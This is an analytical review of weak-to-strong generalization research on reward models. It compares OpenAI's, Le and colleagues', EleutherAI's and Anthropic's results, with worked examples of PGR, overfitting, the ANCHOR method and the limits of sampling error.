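| Rewording each input and rewarding consistent answers | Favours answers that don't depend on wording | Some language datasets | No improvement |
| Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels | Removes many of the wrong labels | Language and chess | Helped only when the labels were very poor |

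Six of the eight entries list no task, so they can't count as evidence that these methods fail on preferences. The researchers may have tested those six methods only on language datasets, where they did much of their quick testing. They also warn that the experiments were preliminary and that they did not fully tune each method, so some might do better with more work.

The weak results for LoRA, weight decay and dropout are perhaps the least surprising. Burns and colleagues found that their large students were already fairly bad at imitating small supervisors, so there was less imitation for these methods to prevent. They suggest that the methods could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

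Training only on confident labels looks like the most promising of these methods for preferences. Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The weak supervisors on the ChatGPT data had accuracies in the 60s or slightly higher, close to the range where the method had worked, but they don't report trying it on preferences. Afzali, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, later reported good results from selecting a weak model's most confident preference labels, but used them to train a language model directly rather than a reward model.

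## What did generative finetuning and early stopping recover?

Burns and colleagues raised PGR on the ChatGPT preference data from about 10% with naive finetuning to about 30–40% by combining two changes. Stopping each training run at its best point added about 5 percentage points, but they could identify that point only because they had the true labels. Training the student first to predict the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points and required no preference labels.

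### Overfitting without repeated examples

Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy on true labels during training. Accuracy typically rose throughout the run when the supervisor and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the student had finished one pass through its half of the data.

Students can overfit to a supervisor's systematic mistakes even when they see each preference pair only once, as these did. All their labels came from a single supervisor. If it tends to favour longer answers, it does so in every batch, and each new pair gives the student more evidence of that habit. Fresh data usually reduces overfitting that comes from memorising repeated examples, but fresh data labelled by the same supervisor makes this kind worse. The student can keep getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels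 on new pairs while it gets worse at predicting human ones.

The initial rise probably comes from the student drawing on its pretraining, which quickly reduces the loss because most of the labels are right. Much of the remaining loss comes from pairs the supervisor mislabeled, and the student can reduce that loss only by learning the supervisor's errors.

Experiments on language datasets fit this account. When Burns and colleagues gave students labels with random errors, the students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels came from a weak model with the same error rate, the students often improved at first and later learned the weak model's mistakes.

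Overfitting appeared at large gaps, even though larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, because copying a supervisor's mistakes can lower a large student's accuracy more. A student whose own knowledge could take it to 75% can lose several points by copying only some of the mistakes of a 65% supervisor, while a student with a ceiling of 66% would lose only one point by copying them all.

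### Why ground-truth early stopping is not a usable method

In ground-truth early stopping, researchers test the student on true labels at intervals during training and keep the version that scores best. In the running example (supervisor 65%, naive student 66%, ceiling 75%), an extra 5 points of PGR would raise the student's accuracy to 66.5%, or five more correct answers per 1,000 pairs.

Some of that gain may be luck. Burns and colleagues note that picking the best of several noisy measurements may slightly overstate accuracy. Suppose a student's true accuracy stayed constant while researchers measured it at ten points in training, each time with an independent random error of about 0.2 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best measurement would average 0.3 points higher than the last, which in the running example is 3 points of PGR from noise alone. Noise can't be the whole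 explanation, because accuracy fell in a regular pattern at large gaps, but a 5-point gain is small enough for noise to matter.

The larger problem is that nobody would have the true labels in the situation the experiment simulates. Burns and colleagues call the procedure "cheating" and use it to estimate how much accuracy the students lose to overfitting. A developer could instead set aside some weakly labelled pairs and stop training when the student no longer gets better at predicting their labels. This tends to stop training too late, because learning the supervisor's mistakes also improves the student's score on weak labels. That is consistent with the method's 10-point shortfall on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues don't report trying it on preferences. Le and colleagues later tested a form of early stopping on public preference data and found that it helped one student and hurt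 another.

Besides better stopping rules, another possible remedy is to change the training data. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, where they report significant overfitting to weak labels in mathematics. They argue that filtering out wrong labels alone can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student generalises badly to hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models. They tested it on two mathematical benchmarks, so it is unclear whether it would help with preferences.

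### How generative finetuning works

Before using any weak labels, generative finetuning trains the pretrained student further on next-word prediction, using each prompt in the preference data followed by one of its candidate answers. It then turns the student into a reward model and trains it on the weak labels, as in naive finetuning.

The added step uses the ordinary language-modelling loss. For a text made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

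loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

so the student lowers its loss by giving a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Burns and colleagues included every candidate answer, even those that human raters had ranked worst, and left out the preferences. Nothing in the text marks an answer as good or bad, so in principle this step gives away none of the true labels.

Generative finetuning was expected to help because it could make concepts more salient, meaning easier to draw out of what the model has learned. Burns and colleagues point to earlier research in which a language model trained on online reviews, without sentiment labels, came to represent sentiment prominently. Representing whether the reviewer is pleased helps a model predict the next word of a review. Similarly, representing whether an answer so far is careful, evasive or confused can help a model predict the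 rest of it. If finetuning makes these differences more salient, the weak labels need only indicate which of them people care about.

The experiment doesn't establish that salience is what changed. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured something close to salience by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on a frozen model's internal activations using true labels. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% on a student first finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on true labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student's own outputs were less accurate than the probe. The researchers report no such measurement for generative finetuning on preferences.

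A simpler explanation is that the base models needed practice with conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on demonstrations of good answers. The naive runs did not include that step. Generative finetuning supplies something similar, although it uses bad answers as well as good ones. The 10% figure may partly reflect a worse starting point than developers normally use.

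### What counts as a fair comparison?

Generative finetuning also improved reward models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling models the same extra step. Otherwise, a student's general improvement as a reward model would have inflated its PGR. Against the higher ceiling, PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, to about 20% to 30%.

Raising the ceiling doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the supervisors in the main experiment didn't get the extra step. Suppose that it makes any large reward model one point more accurate, whatever labels the model later trains on. The ceiling rises from 75% to 76% and the student from 66% to 67%, while the supervisor stays at 65%. PGR becomes

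(67 − 65) / (76 − 65) = 0.18,

up from 0.10, although the student is still 9 points below its ceiling. If the step added two points to both, PGR would be 3/12, or 0.25, which is within the range that the researchers reported. A higher PGR can therefore come from a better model, with no improvement in how well the weak labels draw out what it knows.

Burns and colleagues also ran a version in which both supervisors and students received generative finetuning. PGR improved in this version too, though they show the result only as a chart and don't state the size of the gain. A uniform improvement in every model can't explain this result, because adding one point to all three accuracies in the example would leave PGR at 0.10. Uneven improvement could still explain at least part of it, since PGR would rise to 0.14 if the supervisor gained half a point while the student and ceiling each gained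 a full point.

The main experiment is closer to the future problem, where developers could finetune the AI system but not its human supervisors. However, the version with finetuned supervisors is better evidence that the method improves elicitation.

### What does 30% to 40% amount to?

The gains from generative finetuning and ground-truth early stopping are roughly additive. Adding the separate gains to the starting PGR of 10% would give 25% to 35%, slightly below the 30% to 40% that Burns and colleagues report for the combination. All these figures are approximate, so the difference probably means little.

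The table applies them to the running example. The accuracies are invented, based on the assumption that generative finetuning raises the ceiling by one point and leaves the supervisor at 65%.

| Training | PGR | Ceiling | Student | Extra correct answers per 1,000 pairs, compared with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.10 | 75% | 66.0% | 10 |
| With ground-truth early stopping | 0.15 | 75% | 66.5% | 15 |
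| With generative finetuning | 0.20 to 0.30 | 76% | 67.2% to 68.3% | 22 to 33 |
| With both | 0.30 to 0.40 | 76% | 68.3% to 69.4% | 33 to 44 |

In this example, combining generative finetuning with early stopping gains three to four times as many correct answers as naive finetuning. The student still gets 66 to 77 fewer pairs right out of 1,000 than it would if trained on human labels. For a method that doesn't need true labels, the relevant figure is the one for generative finetuning alone, which leaves at least 70% of the gap unrecovered.

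Burns and colleagues write that the combined result would make reward modelling competitive with the language and chess tasks. The comparison favours reward modelling, because only its figure comes from choosing the stopping point with true labels. Choosing it that way on the language tasks would add about 10 points, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on those tasks without this help.

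Generative finetuning might also make other methods, such as the confidence loss, more useful. In the earlier example, the naive student was right in only 53% of its 150 disagreements with its supervisor. If it gained 33 correct answers instead of 10, it would be right in about 61% of them, and the confidence loss would strengthen correct choices more often. Burns and colleagues report no run that combined the two methods.

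### Leakage from the answers

The answers in the preference data can come from humans or from models stronger than the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that generative finetuning may therefore teach the student some strong behaviour, much as pretraining on human text does. A student that learns to predict a stronger model's answers may learn what good answers look like mostly from those answers and little from the weak labels. Developers of a superhuman system could train it on its own answers, but they would have none from a more capable system.

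Leakage could occur even though the text contains no preference labels. If most of the answers in the data are good, next-word training teaches the student to assign higher probability to good answers. The probability the student assigns to an answer would then be a clue to its quality. The contents of the ChatGPT data aren't public, so outside researchers can't check how strong this clue was.

The run with finetuned supervisors partly controls for leakage, since the small models trained on the same answers. It can't rule leakage out, because a large model may learn more from a strong answer than a small model does. Burns and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that uses only answers written by weaker models, but leave it to future work.

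### Has anyone tested it since?

A short search found no later tests of generative finetuning on public preference data or with students that were already instruction-tuned, though some may exist. Two of the closest later studies did not include the method in their comparisons. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used public chat preferences and a base model as the student, which would have suited such a test well. Its manually tuned baselines included training on all the weak labels and training on only the most confident ones, but not generative finetuning.

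Le and colleagues didn't test generative finetuning either, but their Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, which normally includes next-word training on conversations. That training probably gave them much of what generative finetuning gave OpenAI's base models, although it didn't use the text of the preference datasets. Because both the supervisor and the student in their Llama runs had this training, their naive results are more comparable to OpenAI's runs in which both models had generative finetuning than to the runs that recovered only 10%.

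## Does the failure appear on public preference data, and does the score measure it well?

OpenAI's low result has not appeared consistently on public preference data. In the fullest public test, from May 2026, Le and colleagues trained students from two model families on weak labels for six preference datasets. On average, the Llama students recovered most of the gap, while the Qwen students ended up slightly less accurate than their supervisors. Individual PGRs ranged from about −89% to over 1,000%. The most extreme scores come from datasets where the ceiling model was barely more accurate than the supervisor, so PGR divides a small gain or loss by a gap close to zero.

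### Six datasets and two model families

Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness, and their true labels come from different kinds of judgement. Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless record which of two answers a person chose, and HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so a ceiling model trained on them learns to predict GPT-4's preferences. PKU-SafeRLHF compares safer answers with less safe ones, and RAIL scores answers against several responsible-AI criteria.

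Le and colleagues removed pairs whose two answers had equal scores, then split the remaining training data in half, as OpenAI had. The number of training pairs per student ranged from 3,931 (RAIL) to 57,698 (Anthropic Helpful), and the test sets had 915 to 2,332 pairs.

The Llama and Qwen3 students both had 8 billion parameters. The Llama supervisor had about 1 billion, and the Qwen3 supervisor had 1.7 billion. Le and colleagues trained every model for three epochs with LoRA, a restricted form of finetuning, and report averages over three runs with different random seeds.

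The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset the models trained on, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Student and dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap | Naive student | Naive PGR | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 79.34% | 5.31 | 75.74% | 32% | −40% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.47% | 72.64% | 3.17 | 72.60% | 99% | 70% |
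| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.94% | 77.31% | 2.37 | 76.68% | 73% | 42% |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 70.02% | 72.54% | 2.52 | 73.11% | 123% | 129% |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 89.28% | 3.36 | 90.83% | 146% | 151% |
| Llama, RAIL | 89.21% | 91.06% | 1.85 | 90.24% | 56% | −72% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 79.23% | 3.49 | 72.68% | −88% | −66% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.31% | 0.26 | 71.50% | 173% | 662% |
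| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 76.97% | 77.43% | 0.46 | 76.56% | −89% | −39% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | 71.80% | 72.72% | 0.92 | 73.28% | 161% | 5% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.05% | 0.08 | 88.79% | about 1,000% | 1,538% |
| Qwen, RAIL | 89.31% | 91.98% | 2.67 | 88.80% | −19% | −31% |

The confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning in six of the twelve rows and better in the other six. Its worst result was on HelpSteer3 with Llama, where the student scored 3.8 points below the naively finetuned student and 2.1 points below the supervisor. On average over the twelve rows, it lowered accuracy by about half a point relative to naive finetuning. This agrees with OpenAI's report that the method did not work on preferences, though these students may also have been too small to benefit from it.

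### What a small gap does to PGR

The Llama student gained 1.71 points on HelpSteer3, almost four times the Qwen student's gain of 0.45 points on Anthropic Helpful, but its PGR was 32%, compared with 173% for Qwen. The Llama student's PGR was lower because it had a much larger gap to recover, about 5.3 points compared with about 0.3 (each gain divided by its PGR).

A gap of 0.26 points between supervisor and ceiling is six of the 2,332 test pairs. The naive student got about ten more pairs right than its supervisor, and ten divided by six gives a PGR well above 100%. The same student's PGR would have been about 65% if the ceiling model had got ten more pairs right, and about −270% if the ceiling model had got ten fewer, because it would then have scored below the supervisor. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen gap of 0.08 points is a single test pair out of 1,222.

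Differences of this size are well within sampling error. For a model with accuracy p on n test pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which for 70% accuracy on 2,000 pairs is about 1 percentage point. Comparing two models on the same pairs removes some of this error, because many pairs are easy or hard for both. If the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on 15% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs (an assumed figure), the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points, three times the gap itself. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this error, since every seed uses the same test pairs.

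Even the widest gap in the table gives an imprecise score. HelpSteer3 has only 915 test pairs, so on the same assumption about disagreement, the student's gain of 1.71 points has a standard error of about 1.3 points, or about 24 points of PGR. By itself, the 32% for Llama is therefore compatible with the 10% that OpenAI reported.

The ceilings may also be too low. Five of the twelve naive students beat their ceiling models, which shouldn't happen often if a ceiling reflects the large model's full ability on the task. Some of these cases may be chance. The ceiling models also trained for three epochs on hard labels, which simply mark one answer as better, so they may have memorised individual judgements that do not generalise. The students trained on soft weak labels, which give a smoother training signal. If this difference lowered the ceilings, it also inflated every positive PGR.

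The published averages also call for caution. An average over three runs should correspond to a whole number of correct test pairs only about a third of the time, but 23 of the 24 in-distribution accuracies on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback do. About four in ten of the 216 standard deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none exceeds 0.77. The accuracies may come from single runs, or the tables may contain an error. Either way, the reported spread between seeds is a poor guide to how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

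Dividing the average gain across datasets by the average gap gives a steadier measure than any single PGR, because a near-zero gap can't dominate the result. The Llama students gained an average of 2.6 points out of a gap of 3.1, a pooled PGR of 84%. The Qwen students lost an average of 0.2 points, with a gap of 1.3, for a pooled PGR of −16%. The standard error of the average Llama gain is about 0.4 points, under similar assumptions about disagreement. Recovering a tenth of the gap would have meant a gain of only 0.3 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the Llama students and OpenAI's.

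OpenAI's published code for Burns et al. handles the problem more crudely. Its plotting script leaves out cases where the weaker model scores higher than the stronger one on true labels, then takes the median PGR, which limits the influence of extreme values. The filter still lets through tiny positive gaps, such as the one-pair gap on PKU-SafeRLHF. The accompanying instructions recommend large differences in model size and several seeds, which would make such gaps less common.

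### Why the Llama results do not refute OpenAI's

OpenAI's students were base models, but the Llama models were already instruction-tuned, and the Qwen models appear to have been too, since Le and colleagues give the names of Qwen's chat versions. A high PGR here may therefore show only that weak labels didn't damage judgement the student already had, which is an easier test than eliciting that judgement from a base model.

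The models were also close in size. The Llama student had eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, and the Qwen student had fewer than five times as many. By EleutherAI's rough rule that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, the students used about 64 and 22 times as much compute as their supervisors. Compute in OpenAI's model family varied by a factor of about ten million. Small differences in size usually produce small differences in accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic found in 2022 that the accuracy of its preference models rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the labels leave limited room for improvement.

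The small size gap between supervisor and student explains why the scores are unstable, but not why the Llama scores are high on average. OpenAI's PGR on preferences stayed below about 20% even when the two were relatively close in size. The students' starting point is a more likely explanation, along with the amount and type of data. These students had at most 57,698 weak labels to imitate, probably fewer than OpenAI's students had. On PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, supervisors of 1 to 2 billion parameters agreed with the true labels 86% to 89% of the time, while OpenAI's best ceiling was below 75%. Choosing the safer of two answers in these datasets is evidently much easier than predicting what ChatGPT's labellers preferred.

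The Llama results are evidence against the stronger claim that weak-to-strong training fails on every kind of preference data. But they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's result would change with different data and the same base models, because Le and colleagues changed the models and the data together.

### What happens on a different dataset?

Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a student's improvement carries over to preference data from another source. They tested every student on the two other datasets in its category without further training. For example, a student trained on HelpSteer3 also judged pairs from Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. In-distribution tests can fail to show that a reward model has learned patterns specific to one dataset, and developers would need a reward model to work on conversations unlike its training data.

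They use three measures, all in percentage points of accuracy:

- The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they trained on.
- The out-of-distribution gain is the same subtraction on a different dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to its supervisor, on the original dataset.

The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with the confidence loss beats its supervisor by 8.06 points on a new dataset, Anthropic Helpful, but falls 2.12 points behind it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is 5.94. None of the measures divides by the gap, so a tiny gap can't inflate them.

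Le and colleagues conclude that in-distribution success can hide poor transfer, which is true of absolute accuracy. The naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, not far above chance. Always picking the longer answer would have been right on 59% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs.

The naive students still beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 out-of-distribution comparisons. Their average gain was 2.4 points, twice their in-distribution average, because the supervisors did worse on unfamiliar data. Large models trained on the true labels of the original dataset beat the supervisors by 3.6 points on average in these comparisons, so the pooled PGR is about 68%. For the Qwen students, pooled PGR rose from −16% in-distribution to about 73% on the unfamiliar datasets. Part of that difference must come from how narrow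 the Qwen gaps were in-distribution.

Le and colleagues also calculated how much of the transfer problem comes from weak labels. They took a strong model trained directly on the true labels of the new dataset as the reference point and split each student's shortfall in two:

shortfall = (reference − strong model trained on the original dataset's true labels) + (strong model trained on the original dataset's true labels − student).

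The Llama student above scores 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 61.0% for a large model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels and 72.6% for the reference. About 11.7 points of the student's shortfall from the reference would therefore remain even with perfect HelpSteer3 labels, and weak supervision accounts for the other 6.6.

That is an unusually bad case for weak labels. On average, naive students scored 6.37 points below the reference on new datasets. With true labels, the gap was still 5.22 points, so weak supervision accounted for only 1.15. Most of the gap therefore reflects differences between the datasets, and better methods for learning from weak labels could not remove that part.

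HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. The datasets also have different labellers, labelling rules and sources of answers. Le and colleagues say that all these factors vary together in their tests, so the results don't show which one harms transfer. A simple preference for length is probably not the main cause within the helpfulness group, since labellers preferred the longer answer 56% to 59% of the time in all three datasets.

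### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset's weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards features specific to that dataset, and that the student loses some of its more general knowledge from earlier training as a result. Their proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalises this shift.

Before training, the researchers make a copy of the student and freeze it. As the student trains, both models read each answer, and the method compares their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its output. For an answer with n tokens and hidden states of d numbers each, the drift is

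D = (1 / nd) × Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖²,

where hₜ is the student's hidden state at token t and hₜ′ is the frozen copy's. This is the average squared difference between the two. The loss for a preference pair is then

loss = weak-label loss + λ × (D for answer 1 + D for answer 2).

The weight λ sets how strongly the student is held to its starting point. The calculation ignores prompt tokens, and the main version uses only the last layer, which feeds the final score. The frozen copy is discarded after training. In one representative run, the method added 14% to training time.

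ANCHOR improved the average result both in-distribution and on new datasets:

| Method | Shortfall in-distribution | Shortfall on new datasets | Part of the latter due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the negative value means ANCHOR students slightly outperformed the ceiling models. SEAM, which has the strong model help the weak one write the labels, sometimes transferred well but usually lost a lot of accuracy on the original dataset.

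The weak-label part of the transfer shortfall fell by about 0.9 points, which was most of what could be removed. About half of that improvement comes from the four comparisons, out of 24, in which the students trained on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues chose λ using HelpSteer3 and the Llama models, so the method may suit that dataset somewhat better than the others. They kept the same λ everywhere else, which guards against tuning it separately for each result.

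### Would any limit on finetuning do as well?

Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with four simpler methods that also keep a student close to its starting point. Weight interpolation trains the student naively and then applies only part of the change, here 75%. L2-SP penalises movement in the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Early stopping uses results on validation pairs from the original dataset to decide when to end training. The last method halves the rank of the LoRA update, so that the student has less capacity to change. The table gives each student's gain over its supervisor, in points, after training on HelpSteer3.

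| Method | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic Helpful | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic Helpful | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | −3.84 | −3.17 | −0.58 |
| Smaller LoRA update | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | −3.73 | −3.72 | −3.29 |
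| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 0.33 | −2.61 | 4.69 |

With Llama, all four simpler methods improved transfer to both new datasets, so much of the benefit comes from limiting how far the student moves. L2-SP beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. ANCHOR's clearest advantage is on Anthropic Helpful, where it led L2-SP by 4 points on a test set of 2,332 pairs. Its 0.9-point lead on HelpSteer3 is too small to mean much with 915 pairs.

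On HelpSteer3, the simpler methods made the Qwen student worse, and only ANCHOR kept it level with its supervisor. Early stopping raised the Llama student's gain from 1.71 to 2.47 points but lowered the Qwen student's from −3.06 to −3.84. Training for too long therefore does not seem to have caused the Qwen student's poor result.

ANCHOR transferred less well than naive finetuning in five of the 24 comparisons. For instance, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful gained 2.1 points on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR and 4.6 without it. With ANCHOR, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, and changing λ or the anchored layer didn't fix this. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels also did worse than the small supervisor (58.4% against 59.4%), so the mismatch between the two datasets is probably the cause.

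The evidence suggests but doesn't establish that ANCHOR works by preserving useful representations. Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama students and fitted a linear probe to their hidden states using HelpSteer3's true labels. The probe reached 75.2% on the ANCHOR student and 71.1% on the naive one, so the human choice was easier to read from the ANCHOR student's hidden states. They report no such probe on the model before finetuning, so we can't tell whether naive training damaged its representations or ANCHOR improved them.

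Less drift is not always better, either. Le and colleagues tried three penalty strengths (λ), and the weakest, 0.0001, gave the best or equal-best accuracy in all nine tests. A penalty 100 times stronger kept the hidden states closer to the original but left the student less able to learn the task. They did not test any λ below 0.0001, so an even weaker penalty may work better.

### From pairwise accuracy to choosing answers

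*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce stronger language models after RLHF. PGR, the raw gain and the transfer measures are all calculated from pairwise accuracy, so an improvement in any of them may not lead to a better language model.

In one small check on a more practical task, Le and colleagues had the Llama reward models pick the best of four candidate answers to UltraFeedback prompts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Naive students picked the best answer 53.6% of the time when trained on UltraFeedback itself and 45.2% when trained on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR raised these figures to 55.5% and 48.9%. Across three training datasets, ANCHOR added 2.2 points on average, so in this test the gains in pairwise accuracy carried over to selecting answers. Le and colleagues leave the harder test,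 reinforcement learning, to future work.

### Do other public replications use preference data?

EleutherAI's study is the best-known replication with open models, but it mainly covers language tasks. The team used OpenAI's 22 language datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement. In the discussion, the team mentions reward modelling only as one of OpenAI's findings.

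In EleutherAI's experiments, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four datasets. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. EleutherAI excluded these datasets from its later comparisons because their scores carried no information. The same reasoning applies to preference data, where it would exclude at least the Qwen results on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic Helpful.

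EleutherAI also tried to improve on plain weak-to-strong training by fitting simple classifiers to the large student model's activations. It used these to discard the 10% of weak labels that differed most from their predictions, or to replace the weak labels altogether. Both approaches did poorly on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all the student's knowledge of those tasks. It also argues that results vary so much between tasks that anyone using the technique would need some trustworthy labels to check whether it had worked.

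OpenAI's open-source code includes a task built from Anthropic's public preference data, and the repository contains a chart of the results. The task differs from usual reward modelling because the model is given only one answer from each preference pair, picked at random, and has to classify it as chosen or rejected by a person.

Judging one answer alone is harder than comparing two. Suppose one prompt has answers of quality 9 and 8, and another has answers of quality 3 and 2. A reward model that scores all four correctly gets both pairs right. A classifier that applies a single cut-off to those scores can label at most three of the four answers correctly, because the rejected 8 is better than the chosen 3. The classifier can partly adjust for this because it also reads the prompt, but it still has to guess how good the other answer was. A low PGR on this task could therefore be due to the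 single-answer format as easily as to anything about preferences. The developers also warn that the code doesn't use exactly the same settings as the paper.

This code uses science questions unless the user selects another dataset. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a run on those questions with two sizes of GPT-2. The supervisor scored 65.0%, the ceiling 69.9% and the student 65.5%, which gives a PGR of about 10%, matching OpenAI's figure for reward models. This is a single run with very small models, and the student's half-point gain over the supervisor is well within sampling error. Still, it shows that a PGR of 10% can occur without preference data.

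*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, October 2025) uses public preference data but a different outcome measure. Supervisors trained on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs labelled harmlessness pairs for a larger student. This tests a supervisor on unfamiliar data, whereas Le and colleagues kept the supervisor on familiar data and tested the trained student on unfamiliar data. In an image experiment with the same kind of shift, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

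Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, so that it has some ability of its own before it begins to weight them differently. On preference data, they report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. They trained the language model directly on the preferences and had GPT-4o judge its answers, so the figure can't be compared with a reward model's accuracy or with a PGR calculated from that accuracy.

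Anthropic's experiments are closer to OpenAI's set-up because they used a base model as the student. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that, on public chat preferences, the best methods two researchers could tune by hand in a week recovered 23% of the gap. That is far below the pooled 84% for the instruction-tuned Llama students. The difference fits the idea that a student's earlier training matters a great deal, though the two studies also differ in their models, data and methods.

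## What did Anthropic's automated search for better methods find?

Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways of training on weak labels. Within five days, the agents raised PGR on a set of chat preferences to 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two researchers had tuned by hand. But the agents could check every attempt against the true labels. One of the discovered methods was later tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

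### Two models, four baselines and nine agents

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer-generation base model with about eight times as many parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the supervisor does better than chance, a training run takes less than two hours, and the gap between the models is substantial. A wide gap also makes PGR steadier than in the public comparisons where the supervisor and ceiling were less than a point apart.

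The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined unseen pairs from those two datasets with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two reward-model benchmarks not used for training.

The student read both answers together and gave the probability that answer A was better than answer B, whereas a reward model usually scores each answer separately. A model that reads both answers can be swayed by which one comes first, and some of the discovered methods correct for this.

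For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work:

- naive finetuning on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about;
- unsupervised elicitation, which takes training labels from the student itself;
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

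The best of the four baselines scored 0.23. Wen and colleagues plot the other scores without giving numbers, but they say most baselines reached only about 0.2. In their chart captions, they describe the human baseline once as OpenAI's method and once as the strongest baseline, so 0.23 is probably the score for naive finetuning.

The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment and shared findings and code with the others. An agent could submit predictions for the test pairs to a server, which kept the true labels and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The search took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000. In a second run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though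 Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

The comparison with the human baseline is weak evidence of who is better at research, because the two researchers were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, combine them and build on each other's code.

### What the discovered methods do

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods but don't say which method reached 0.97.

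| Method | PGR | How it uses the weak labels | What it takes from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | To orient a probe, then as training labels | A direction in its hidden states, and its consistency |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | As evidence to weigh against the student's view | Its own choice between the answers |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | As training labels for half the pairs | Which pairs resemble each other |
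| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | As training labels for all pairs | Nothing beyond ordinary finetuning |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | To train models that relabel the data | Its predictions, and how easily it learns each pair |

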